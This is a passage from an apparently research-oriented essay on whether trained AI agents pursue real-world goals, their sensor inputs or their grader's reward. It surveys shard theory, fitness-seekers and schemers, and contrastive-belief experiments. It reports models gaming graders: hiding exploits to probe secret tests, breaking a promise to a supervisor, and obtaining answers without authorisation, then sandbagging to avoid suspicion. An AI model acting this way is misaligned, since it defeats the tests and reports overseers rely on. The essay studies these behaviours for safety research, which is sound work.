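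Penalties on the reporter have similar problems. One could penalise it for using anything the predictor computes late, since a human simulator seems to need the finished video, which comes last, whereas a direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. But if a thief disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out, the predictor may compute that people will think the diamond is safe before computing whether it is safe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for more varied answers, on the idea that a direct translator's answers would vary more. A human simulator could match that variety by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

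These counterexamples show that training can favor a human simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, and treat a training method as inadequate if it fails in any plausible situation. For a real network, the result would depend on how much its concepts differ from human ones and whether it already has a model of people. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained together with its predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's knowledge of human behavior. The human simulator would then need far fewer additional bits than if it had to encode that knowledge itself.

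### When the learner is a policy

Learning the observer's errors helps a system predict labels, but it doesn't always help an agent earn reward. Suppose the observer presses the button by mistake every evening at nine. Learning this helps a system predict presses. An agent gets the nine o'clock press whatever its goal is, so the mistake doesn't favour one goal over another. The exception is when fetching apricots takes effort, because an agent that pursues presses can skip it at nine. Wax apricots do favour some goals, because only an agent willing to deliver them gets the extra presses. Reward therefore reflects only the part of the example's 1,414 bits that comes from mistakes the agent can cause.

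This advantage is selection pressure, not inductive bias, whether it works through labels or reward. When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the pointing-finger argument gives no reason to expect either goal. It also doesn't support input-side goals, because fooling the agent's own camera doesn't get the button pressed.

A network also can't use a model of the observer before it has one. Arbital allows for a system that understands only strawberries during development and learns about human psychology later, in which case the problem would appear only once the system is quite capable. One reply is that the system's goal may be settled by then, as shard theory would suggest.

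Wrong labels, though, keep affecting a classifier trained on cross-entropy after it has learned the main concept. A network that can't distinguish the wrong labels from the correct ones will settle at about 98 percent confidence. Each of the 9,800 correct labels then pulls on the weights with a strength of 0.02, and each of the 200 wrong ones with a strength of 0.98. The pulls in each group total 196, so the two groups balance. If the network later learns any feature that separates them, the balance breaks and training starts to use that feature. An early goal is safe from this only if training stops or if the network keeps its goal separate from its predictions, as the historian does.

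Many policies never receive their reward as input. If such a policy held a card in front of the camera, it would learn nothing from doing so during the episode. Training might change its weights afterwards, but only if it had happened to try the card. Cohen and colleagues' agent, by contrast, observes its reward, compares explanations of it and plans its own tests.

Pope and Turner's shard theory implies that an agent may not pursue reward even if it understands exactly where its reward comes from, just as most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward circuits. Cohen answers that people also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, and so aren't a good guide to systems that learn only from reward. But shard theory already includes genetically specified reward circuits, and it isn't clear that innate drives require anything more.

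Cohen's other reply is stronger. It concerns an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to notice what earned reward in its first attempts, form hypotheses about the cause, and act on them in later attempts. An agent that is good at this must be able to pursue reward deliberately, whatever its deeper motives are. Cohen thinks it would find the same strategy useful elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an agent could use reward to work out the rules of a new game but ignore it in a kitchen where it already knows what to do.

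As the video-game case shows, the missing observation matters least for an agent that learns new tasks from feedback. Such an agent has to receive the feedback, so it can compare the distal and proximal models as Cohen and colleagues describe. A critic fits their argument even better, because learning the evaluator's predictable mistakes improves its predictions of reward. It is less certain that the critic's preferences carry over to the policy, since the actor and critic in CoinRun learned different goals.

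## Reward-seeking in trained agents

Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that maximises its reward, but researchers disagree about whether training with reward produces one. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, argued that by default it doesn't. On his view, reward works like a chisel that carves habits into the network with each update, and those habits need not be directed at getting reward.

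*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* repeats one of Turner's examples, a pattern for picking up trash. If a robot gets reward for grabbing trash, training might strengthen a rule like "if something near the centre of view looks like trash, reach for it". The rule earns plenty of reward but doesn't refer to it. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, points out that in the extreme case a network could score perfectly without any concept of reward, by memorising a table of good actions for every training environment.

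A reward-seeking agent chooses actions because it expects them to score well with whatever grades it. In the apricot kitchen, a reward-seeker fetches apricots because it expects them to bring reward, so it has a feedback-side goal. An agent with the kind of habits Turner describes also fetches apricots, and it gets the same reward as long as the causal chain is intact.

### Motivations that get themselves selected

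*The behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2025, has room for both kinds of agent. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, meaning any computation inside an AI that affects what the AI does. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. One way to measure this is to remove the pattern and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If a robot grabs nearby trash 90 percent of the time with a pattern and 10 percent of the time without it, the pattern's influence in that situation is

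0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.5 bits

Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence. To predict which patterns will gain, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the answers. In simplified form, the graph runs:

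code → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → weight update → influence after release → long-term effects

This extends the feedback branch beyond the weight update, to what the finished AI does and what comes of it.

A motivation does well in training if acting on it increases its influence on the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent wants the training log to show a high reward. The log holds only a copy of the reward, so editing it doesn't affect the weights. If the agent can edit the log, it will, and training won't strengthen the motivation. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises the real reward as well as the copy, so training does strengthen the motivation. An input-side goal is in much the same position once the agent can hold a photograph up to the sensor.

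Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible on this graph:

- Fitness-seekers pursue influence after release, or a close cause of it such as reward.
- Schemers pursue something that influence would bring about, such as long-term power, and seek reward as a means to it.
- Optimal kludges are collections of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward.

In a kitchen where wax apricots sometimes fool the observer, a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge all collect every available reward, unlike an agent that wants only real apricots. The fitness-seeker might simply want reward. The schemer might want to cover the country in orchards one day, and earn reward now so that its designers keep using it. The kludge might want real apricots on the plate but also habitually grab wax ones when nothing else is in reach.

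When the reward is flawed, selection therefore favours all three over the intended goal, but it doesn't favour any one of them over the others. Which one the agent learns depends on the implicit prior, which includes inductive bias.

### The case for goals just upstream of selection

Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) that fitness-seeking has two advantages. It is simple, because a single goal covers every situation and training can strengthen it in all of them. It also requires no extra reasoning, whereas a schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether something else would serve it better. If that check never changes what the schemer does in training, nothing maintains it. The check might then disappear, leaving an agent that just wants reward.

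This is the most direct argument that inductive biases favor goals near the end of the feedback branch. An agent with a goal far upstream, such as passing the correct tests, needs other motivations as well to collect all the reward. An agent with a goal downstream of the weight update has to do extra reasoning. The simplest goal that earns all the reward lies between the two, close to selection.

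*The behavioral selection model* mentions a counterargument based on counting: many long-term goals would lead an agent to scheme, but few goals are close causes of selection. Many slightly more complex options can together be more likely than one simple option, as with Mingard and colleagues' functions.

A bigger problem for Mallen's argument is that "do what the user asks" is also a single goal that covers every situation, and it doesn't require long-term planning either. If the grader rewards exactly what users ask for, both of the advantages he gives for reward-seeking apply equally to obedience. On his argument, reward-seeking has an advantage over obedience only where the grader makes mistakes, and that advantage comes from selection pressure. Mallen accepts that developers can reduce this pressure. One way is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that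 it may use an exploit, so that a model that uses it is still following instructions.

Reward isn't the only goal close to selection, either. An agent might care about the total reward for an episode, or only about the return on its current action:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

An action's return is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Basic reinforcement-learning algorithms strengthen an action in proportion to its return, so return affects the weight update more directly than reward does. If γ is 0.9, an agent that pursued return would take 1 point now over 1.05 points a step later, because the later points would count for 0.945. An agent that pursued the undiscounted total for the episode would wait. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the two agents then behave identically,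 so training can't favour either.

An agent might instead want influence after release. To distinguish such an agent from a reward-seeker, Mallen suggests "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training in an isolated container. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it, while an influence-seeker should decline. The difficulty is getting the AI to believe the offer.

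### What can hold reward-seeking back

Soubki and colleagues varied how common a trait initially was in their table of probabilities and how strongly it was associated with rewarded actions. Their equation tracked the trait's changes very well. But a trait that no action displayed couldn't spread, however strong its link with reward. Likewise, if a language model never thinks about its grader, training can't strengthen such thoughts.

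*The behavioral selection model* holds that habits from imitating text still substantially shape current models after reinforcement learning, but predicts that this effect will weaken as developers train harder. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also studies how the starting point affects later training and lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics among its main ideas.

Chance events early in training also matter. A model might try a reward hack a few times, get caught, and never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward. This fits Turner's view that each update depends on the model's existing habits. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that if motivations depend heavily on such histories, their graph won't help much to predict a model's motivations.

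Training may also require only narrow habits. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a model with a separate motivation for each could collect nearly all the reward. The essay cites a model studied by researchers at Anthropic that was motivated to reward hack when coding but behaved well in chat. However, narrow motivations do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Whenever a model has no habit for a task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens the more general motive to score well.

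### How varied training could tip the balance

*Physics of RL* turns this last point into a toy model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into two types, depending on whether the model reasons about getting reward. The expected reward is then

R = p·s + (1 − p)·ℓ

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of those attempts, and ℓ is the average reward of the others. The essay calls ℓ the "local skill", because it comes from heuristics that may work in only one environment. Both s and ℓ can reach the maximum, so a fully trained model could earn full reward either way.

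Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of a hidden number. If training moves the hidden number z behind p in the direction that increases R fastest, then

dz/dt = p·(1 − p)·(s − ℓ)

Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as the skill gap, s − ℓ, is positive, but very slowly when p is tiny. Each skill also improves faster the more the model uses it, so a model that rarely reasons about reward mostly improves its local skill.

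In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete local heuristics in two ways. It might start out more skilled, with the heuristics improving too slowly to catch up, or it might start out equally skilled and improve faster.

Adding environments changes the race, because what a model learns in one partly carries over to the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

- a model reasons about reward in 1 of every 1,000 attempts
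- the skill gap is 0.5 until local heuristics close it, after 500 units of training time
- each environment passes on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other, while local heuristics don't transfer

With one environment, reward-seeking rises only from 0.1 to 0.13 percent of attempts before the gap closes. Reaching half of all attempts would have taken about 2,000 units. With 32 environments, the push toward reward-seeking is four times as strong, and it reaches half of all attempts just before the gap closes. If reward-seeking starts at 1 in 10,000 attempts instead, reaching half in that time takes about 390 environments.

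The essay's own simulations show a similar trade-off. The number of environments needed, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, forms roughly a straight line. The pattern also holds when the environments differ, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

The conclusion depends mostly on those provisos. A reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on local skill in every environment, the extra reasoning adds work for little benefit, so a model shouldn't learn it. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. The toy model favours anything that transfers, which could include doing what the user asks. *Physics of RL* admits that several of its assumptions are unrealistic and proposes testing them on language models built to have known skill gaps.

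In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on real reinforcement-learning pipelines. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when the amount of computation is fixed. Fixing computation helps separate the effect of variety from that of longer training, because adding environments often lengthens a run.

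### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An obedient model and a reward-seeker behave identically while the grader rewards obedience. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too.

The false beliefs were instilled through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages in which some claim is true. They were not put in the prompt because a capable model may spot the trick and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents described what various parties wanted from code, but not how AI models responded, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

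Teaching a model one belief at a time didn't work, because a model that learns what its grader likes may infer that users like it too. In an early test, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model then learned that EU law required a certain coding style, it adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support EU law.

The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. For a coding feature f, one copy of the model learned that the grader G wants f and another party D wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

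gap = R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

where R is the share of answers with the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, they mostly used the difference in log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)).

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The features were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a Python list with a compact "comprehension" or a loop.

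To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each version. The grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than when the preferences were swapped. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version hadn't learned its role well, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

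They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies to cover every pair of parties, every feature and both directions.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to all the documents. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks but mixed on a set of real-world programming exercises.

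Another experiment tested honesty instead of matters of taste. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, along with the log-odds calculated from the two rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
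|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87 percent is close to its rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed a great deal. By default, the late checkpoint behaved as if completion earned a high score. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, and the researchers suspect this is because all of the documents drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model has an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

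In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that unit tests would decide its grade, and broke the promise anyway. In another, it recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. The second transcript suggests a less worrying explanation, that training made the model recall facts about graders more readily without making it more motivated to please them. The flat results for the other pairs count against a general improvement in recall, but not against an improvement specific to facts about graders. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and found none that adequately explained the rise.

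They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it is unclear why the results differ. Still, the finding counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers always makes a model more reward-seeking.

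The method can't determine exactly where on the feedback branch a model's goal lies. Models that pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, models that pursue the reward or the weight update, and schemers that need approval to reach some other goal would all follow the grader.

### Models that reason about their graders

Some models mention their graders without special prompting. The same team's *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a late o3 checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. In the paper's reward-seeking tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned what the grader would reward in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so they must sometimes have done so without mentioning it.

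Højmark and colleagues collect similar evidence from other sources. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that reasoning about graders increased over the same o3 training run. In tests by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Giving up points makes sense for a reward-seeker only if it expects to lose more by getting caught.

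Anthropic has also examined its models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. The model's training reward fell when researchers suppressed its representation of the grader. However, Anthropic reports that the model's behaviour changed mostly in superficial ways, such as showing fewer of the stylistic habits that graders reward.

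An agent can think about a grader without seeking its approval. For example, an agent that wants to do what the user asked might read the tests to find out what the user meant, as a student might think about the examiner to work out what a badly worded question means.

Researchers disagree about how to describe these models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, finds that current misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning rejected the common view that it simply sought reward on the episode, and concluded that "we can't tell what it is". Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes looks past the current reward and considers how its actions during training will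 shape its later behaviour.

### Is the rise bias or selection?

Selection pressure could explain most of this. The two cheating models became more sensitive to their graders after training that rewarded cheating. The drop in Fable 5's reward is more direct evidence, because it suggests that representing the grader increased the model's reward, which the toy model describes as a positive skill gap.

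The evidence for inductive bias is weaker. The early o3 checkpoint favored the grader by 16 points, and the original gpt-oss-120b also favored it. But both models had already gone through some reinforcement learning, so this preference might come from earlier selection. Testing a model before any reinforcement learning would give a cleaner measurement, though researchers may not be able to interpret how a model responds to the documents if it hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant.

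Selection pressure and inductive bias can also work together. In *Physics of RL*, the skill gap is a form of selection pressure, while the starting probability of reward-seeking, the speed at which each skill improves and the amount that transfers are properties of the learner. Both routes can eventually earn full reward, so which one the model ends up on depends on both a temporary advantage in reward and the learner's inductive biases.

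To test whether reward-seeking comes from an inductive bias or from selection for exploiting or guessing at the grader, one could train two copies of the same checkpoint on the same tasks. One copy would get ordinary graders. The other would get graders with every known exploit repaired, and instructions that spell out exactly what earns reward, so that guessing about the grader gains nothing. If the contrastive gap grew equally in both copies, selection for exploiting or guessing at the grader couldn't be the reason. If it grew only in the first, the rise could be explained without an inductive bias towards reward-seeking.

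Repairs are never perfect, so the experimenters should also measure any advantage that remains. They could compare the rewards of attempts at the same task with and without reasoning about the grader, then use Soubki and colleagues' equation to predict how fast the reasoning should spread. If it spreads faster than the covariance term predicts, that would suggest a cause other than selection on the behaviour they measured, which could be an inductive bias or selection on a related trait they missed.

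It is harder here to shift the evidence towards the other goal, the way the wax-apricot episodes did, because no correct, predictable reward penalises a reward-seeker that understands it. If developers rewarded a model for ignoring its grader's usual preferences, a reward-seeker that knew this would ignore them too. False clues about the grader would lower its reward, but it might come to distrust the clues and keep seeking reward.

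## How to measure the distance of a goal

An experiment to measure a goal's distance from the sensor needs several goals that earn the same reward in training but call for different actions afterwards. Yudkowsky sketched such an experiment on Arbital, as a toy problem about environmental goals.

### Yudkowsky's toy problem

Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment. The designers want E₁ to be 1, which means an apricot is on the plate. The agent receives a reward R and a percept S, which represents the camera's picture and depends on the hidden variables in a complicated way. It outputs an action A that affects what happens next.

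Training has two phases. In the first, the experimenter restricts the agent's actions, for example by clipping each number it outputs to between 0 and 0.5, so only the first m hidden variables change while the rest stay at zero. R then always equals E₁. In the second phase, the experimenter lifts the restriction, so the agent can also change the remaining variables. Some of their values bring reward even when E₁ is 0, and this reward is easier to get than the reward for apricots.

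Yudkowsky expected an agent trained by current methods to produce apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier reward in the second. A solution would be a training method whose agents use their new actions to produce apricots more effectively.

He also warned about a false solution. Suppose one part of the percept, S₁, always matches E₁, whatever the agent does. An agent that pursued S₁ would keep producing apricots and would seem to have solved the problem. Outside the simulation, a capable agent could put a screen in front of any sensor, and S₁ would no longer match E₁. So the agent must at some point be able to interfere with every part of its input, including any extra signal the designers add to detect tampering. Arbital's shorter version of the problem likewise requires an agent that could spoof its own senses but pursues the real object anyway.

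Yudkowsky marked the problem as untested, and nobody seems to have published an exact test since. Stuart Armstrong posed an older, related puzzle in 2015 about a robot that earns reward for pushing a block into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a block going in, so the robot can push in several if it first puts a block in the camera's line of sight. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a small learning agent that seemed to start putting a block in the camera's row after about 30,000 actions, though its programmers found it hard to tell what it had learned. Blocking the camera earned more reward, so selection pressure would explain the behavior even without an inductive bias.

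The closest recent experiment is in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026). Agents first trained in a "Safe" version of a small game and then in a "Full" version with an added exploit. In one game the agent waters tomatoes, and the Full version contains a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. Ordinary learners began using the exploits, as Yudkowsky expected.

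This doesn't show what the agents were pursuing at the end of the first phase, because they kept learning from reward in the second. Opryshko and colleagues did test networks that stopped learning after the first phase, but they did so to show how much further learning helps. An agent that has never met the bucket doesn't know what it does, so ignoring it would be weak evidence about the agent's goal. The bucket also changes both the picture and the reward, so an agent with either an input-side or a feedback-side goal would favour it.

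Their own method lets an agent learn from a new experience only if the resulting policy scores at least as well by the agent's current estimate of value. This prevented the exploits, but in the tomato game it worked only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Without one, the estimate couldn't distinguish a watered tomato from one that only looked watered because of the bucket. As with the thermostat, the agent might have been mistaken about the tomatoes rather than pursuing an input-side goal.

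### A fuller design

Nobody has run the experiment proposed below. Two of its ideas come from Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of suggestions without results. He proposed training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where they differ. He also proposed showing an agent its previous reward during training and changing the displayed number in the test. An agent that learned its goal from the display should follow the new number, while one that absorbed the original goal should keep pursuing it or do badly on both the original goal and the displayed reward.

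Take a simulated kitchen in which four things can be true or false:

- **Object:** an apricot is on the plate.
- **Image:** the agent's camera shows an apricot on the plate.
- **Grader's signal:** a simulated grader who watches the plate has lit a lamp. The training program pays the reward when the lamp is lit.
- **Score display:** a counter in the agent's view has gone up. It copies the reward, so faking it earns nothing.

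The agent can fake the last three by placing a card over the lens, flipping a switch for the lamp, and turning a dial for the counter. The experiment has three stages.

1. The agent learns to bring about each of the four separately, on command, for equal reward. The commands are arbitrary symbols. Practice continues until it succeeds equally often at all four, by which time it knows what each tool does.
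2. The experimenter locks the tools away and introduces a fifth symbol. Fetching an apricot is now the only way to earn reward, and it makes all four things true at once.
3. The experimenter freezes the weights, unlocks the tools, shows the fifth symbol and offers choices in which the four disagree.

The first stage deals with the bucket problem because the agent has used every tool. But by the second stage the network already has all four goals, so the experiment only measures which of them the network attaches the new symbol to. A pretrained model with ready-made concepts is in a similar position. To find out which goal a blank network would build, the experimenter could replace the first stage with practice at predicting what the tools do, without rewarding the agent for using them.

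The four goals should also be equally predictive and equally available. They are already equally predictive, because they always agree in the second stage. To compare availability, the experimenter can train fresh networks on each goal alone, with the other three varying at random, and count the steps until the networks succeed 95 percent of the time. If the image takes 1 million steps and the object 2 million, adding noise to the image or making the fruit easier to identify by touch can close the gap. It also helps to check exactly what the network receives. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the images in the original maze experiment had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time.

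If distal states are usually harder to extract because light and distance scramble them, that may be a real reason for networks to favour nearby goals. Matching near and distal goals on availability removes this reason, so the matched experiment measures the effect of nearness apart from availability. It would be worth also running an unmatched experiment, which measures the two effects together.

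Yudkowsky's warning also applies to touch. If the agent can feel the apricot and no tool can fake the feeling, an agent that pursued the feeling would look like one that pursued fruit. The kitchen therefore also needs a rubber apricot, and some choices must let the agent fool all its senses at once. The agent would know from its practice in the first stage that the result was fake, even though it couldn't see or feel any difference afterwards.

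Finally, the experimenter should swap the objects' appearances between runs. In half of the runs the lamp is a blue square and the counter a green bar, and in the other half the reverse. The image can't swap appearances with the object it depicts, but the card can swap with the tongs that the agent uses to fetch fruit. If agents simply prefer whichever tool is orange, 45 of 50 might choose the image when the card is orange and 5 of 50 when the tongs are. Half of the agents would then choose the image overall, which shows no preference for either goal.

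### Breaking one link at a time

Three links connect the four things: object to image, object to grader's signal, and grader's signal to display. Each test breaks one link, which splits the four things into two groups, and makes the agent choose between them. For example, when a test breaks only the link to the image, the lamp and the counter still depend on the apricot, so all three stay in the same group.

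| What the agent pursues | Object–image link cut | Object–signal link cut | Signal–display link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | object | object | signal |
| Image | image | object | signal |
| Grader's signal | object | signal | signal |
| Score display | object | signal | display |

Each goal gives a different row. No fixed set of positive weights on the four things would produce the other four possible rows. For example, an agent that chose the image in the first test would have to value it more than the other three combined, so it couldn't also choose the display in the third.

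The table can still give the wrong answer when an agent has mixed goals. For example, an agent might give the image a weight of 0.3, the object and the signal 0.25 each, and the display 0.2. The object's side wins by 0.7 to 0.3 in the first test and by 0.55 to 0.45 in the second, and the signal's side wins by 0.8 to 0.2 in the third. These results match the object's row, even though the agent gives the image the most weight. A follow-up test should therefore compare only two of the four at a time. To compare the object and the image, the experimenter sends the grader away and blanks the counter, so that the agent's choice affects neither the grader nor the counter.

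Each test also needs a check that the agent is still competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used episode length. Their trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. When they replaced one of the objects with a blue line, some agents lost their way, and a wandering agent's choices aren't evidence of its goal. They also found that an agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on an invisible second one about 20 percent of the time, so reaching an object first in 80 percent of episodes already counted as a full preference for it.

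In the kitchen, the experimenter can repeat the original four commands after the test to check whether the agent has forgotten how to use the card, since forgetting alone could lead it to choose the fruit. The report should keep agents that fail this check as a separate group, because dropping them could skew the results if agents with one kind of goal forget more often.

An agent might also be drawn to a tool that is useless. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing, and the model picked it up in 17 percent of attempts. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with the key 67 percent of the time. The kitchen therefore needs control episodes in which the card is present but doesn't fit the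 lens.

### If 64 of 100 agents follow the image

Suppose the experimenter trains 100 agents, each from its own random starting weights, and gives each agent 1,000 choices between the object and the image alone. An agent counts as following the image if it chooses the image more than half the time. Suppose 64 agents meet this threshold.

The standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 73 percent. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 150 sets of 100 tosses. This would be good evidence of a lean towards the image in this kitchen, but the size of the lean would be quite uncertain.

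In log-odds the lean is ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.58, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.98. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.83 bits. If every extra bit of description halved a goal's probability, the image would be less than one bit simpler than the object for these networks. A difference of 20 or 50 bits, as in the earlier arithmetic, would make practically every agent choose the same way, so a split of 64 to 36 would be hard to reconcile with a large difference in description length unless something else nearly offset it.

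The calculation uses 100 agents and not 100,000 choices. Treating each choice as independent would shrink the interval to between 63.7 and 64.3 percent, which is far too narrow, because an agent that follows the image in one episode will probably do so in the next. If m is the number of choices per agent and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same agent, then N choices are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

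independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 100,000 choices are worth about 200. With ρ at 1, they are worth 100.

Real agents do differ this much. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, then made them choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem. In a later batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing that agent a million times would give a very precise estimate of an untypical preference.

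Agents that share a pretrained network aren't fully independent either. If the experimenter fine-tunes 100 copies of one language model, the result applies to that model, and a claim about language models in general needs several pretraining runs. The four o3 checkpoints in Højmark and colleagues' study have the same limitation because they came from a single run.

One hundred agents are just enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rate of 64 percent. The same chance of detecting a true rate of 55 percent would take about 780 agents, which is feasible in a small environment. Each agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, so 780 would take 520 hours. Each took 40 hours in the original maze, so 780 would take 31,200 hours.

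### Results that would count against the bias

The experimenters should decide before training what would refute a lean towards the input. Several results would:

- The interval lies entirely below 50 percent. Networks then lean towards the object.
- The interval is narrow and includes 50 percent. About 2,400 agents would give a margin of two points either way, and a result of 50 percent would then rule out any lean worth worrying about. The same result from 100 agents would leave a lean of up to 60 percent possible.
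- The lean appears in the unmatched experiment and vanishes in the matched one. Networks would then favour nearby goals only because those are easier to extract, and an engineer could remove the lean by changing the input.
- The lean reverses when the card and the tongs swap looks.

The feedback branch needs its own test, between the object and the grader's signal, with its own interval. The experimenter can also run a stricter check here by adding the grader's belief as a step between the two. If agents favor nearer goals, they should prefer the signal to the belief and the belief to the object. If they preferred the belief to both, nearness alone could not explain their preference. Other people's opinions might simply be a prominent concept for them, as Roger and colleagues suspect is true of language models.

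A result from one experimental setup could not settle the question for all networks. A preference for goals close to the sensor would be much more convincing if it appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers, under several training algorithms, than if it were larger but appeared in only one of these cases.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Counting choices isn't the only way to measure goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision, their score is

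MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(d) − log(1/n) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The model agent π_β picks option d from n options with probability proportional to e^(β·U(d)), where U(d) is the expected utility of d. The parameter β sets how strongly the model agent responds to differences in utility, so agents that don't always pick the best option can also get a positive score.

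In their example, a mouse moves towards some cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting β predicts the same 80 percent, with an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing evenly between the two options gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options. An agent scores zero for anything it can't affect.

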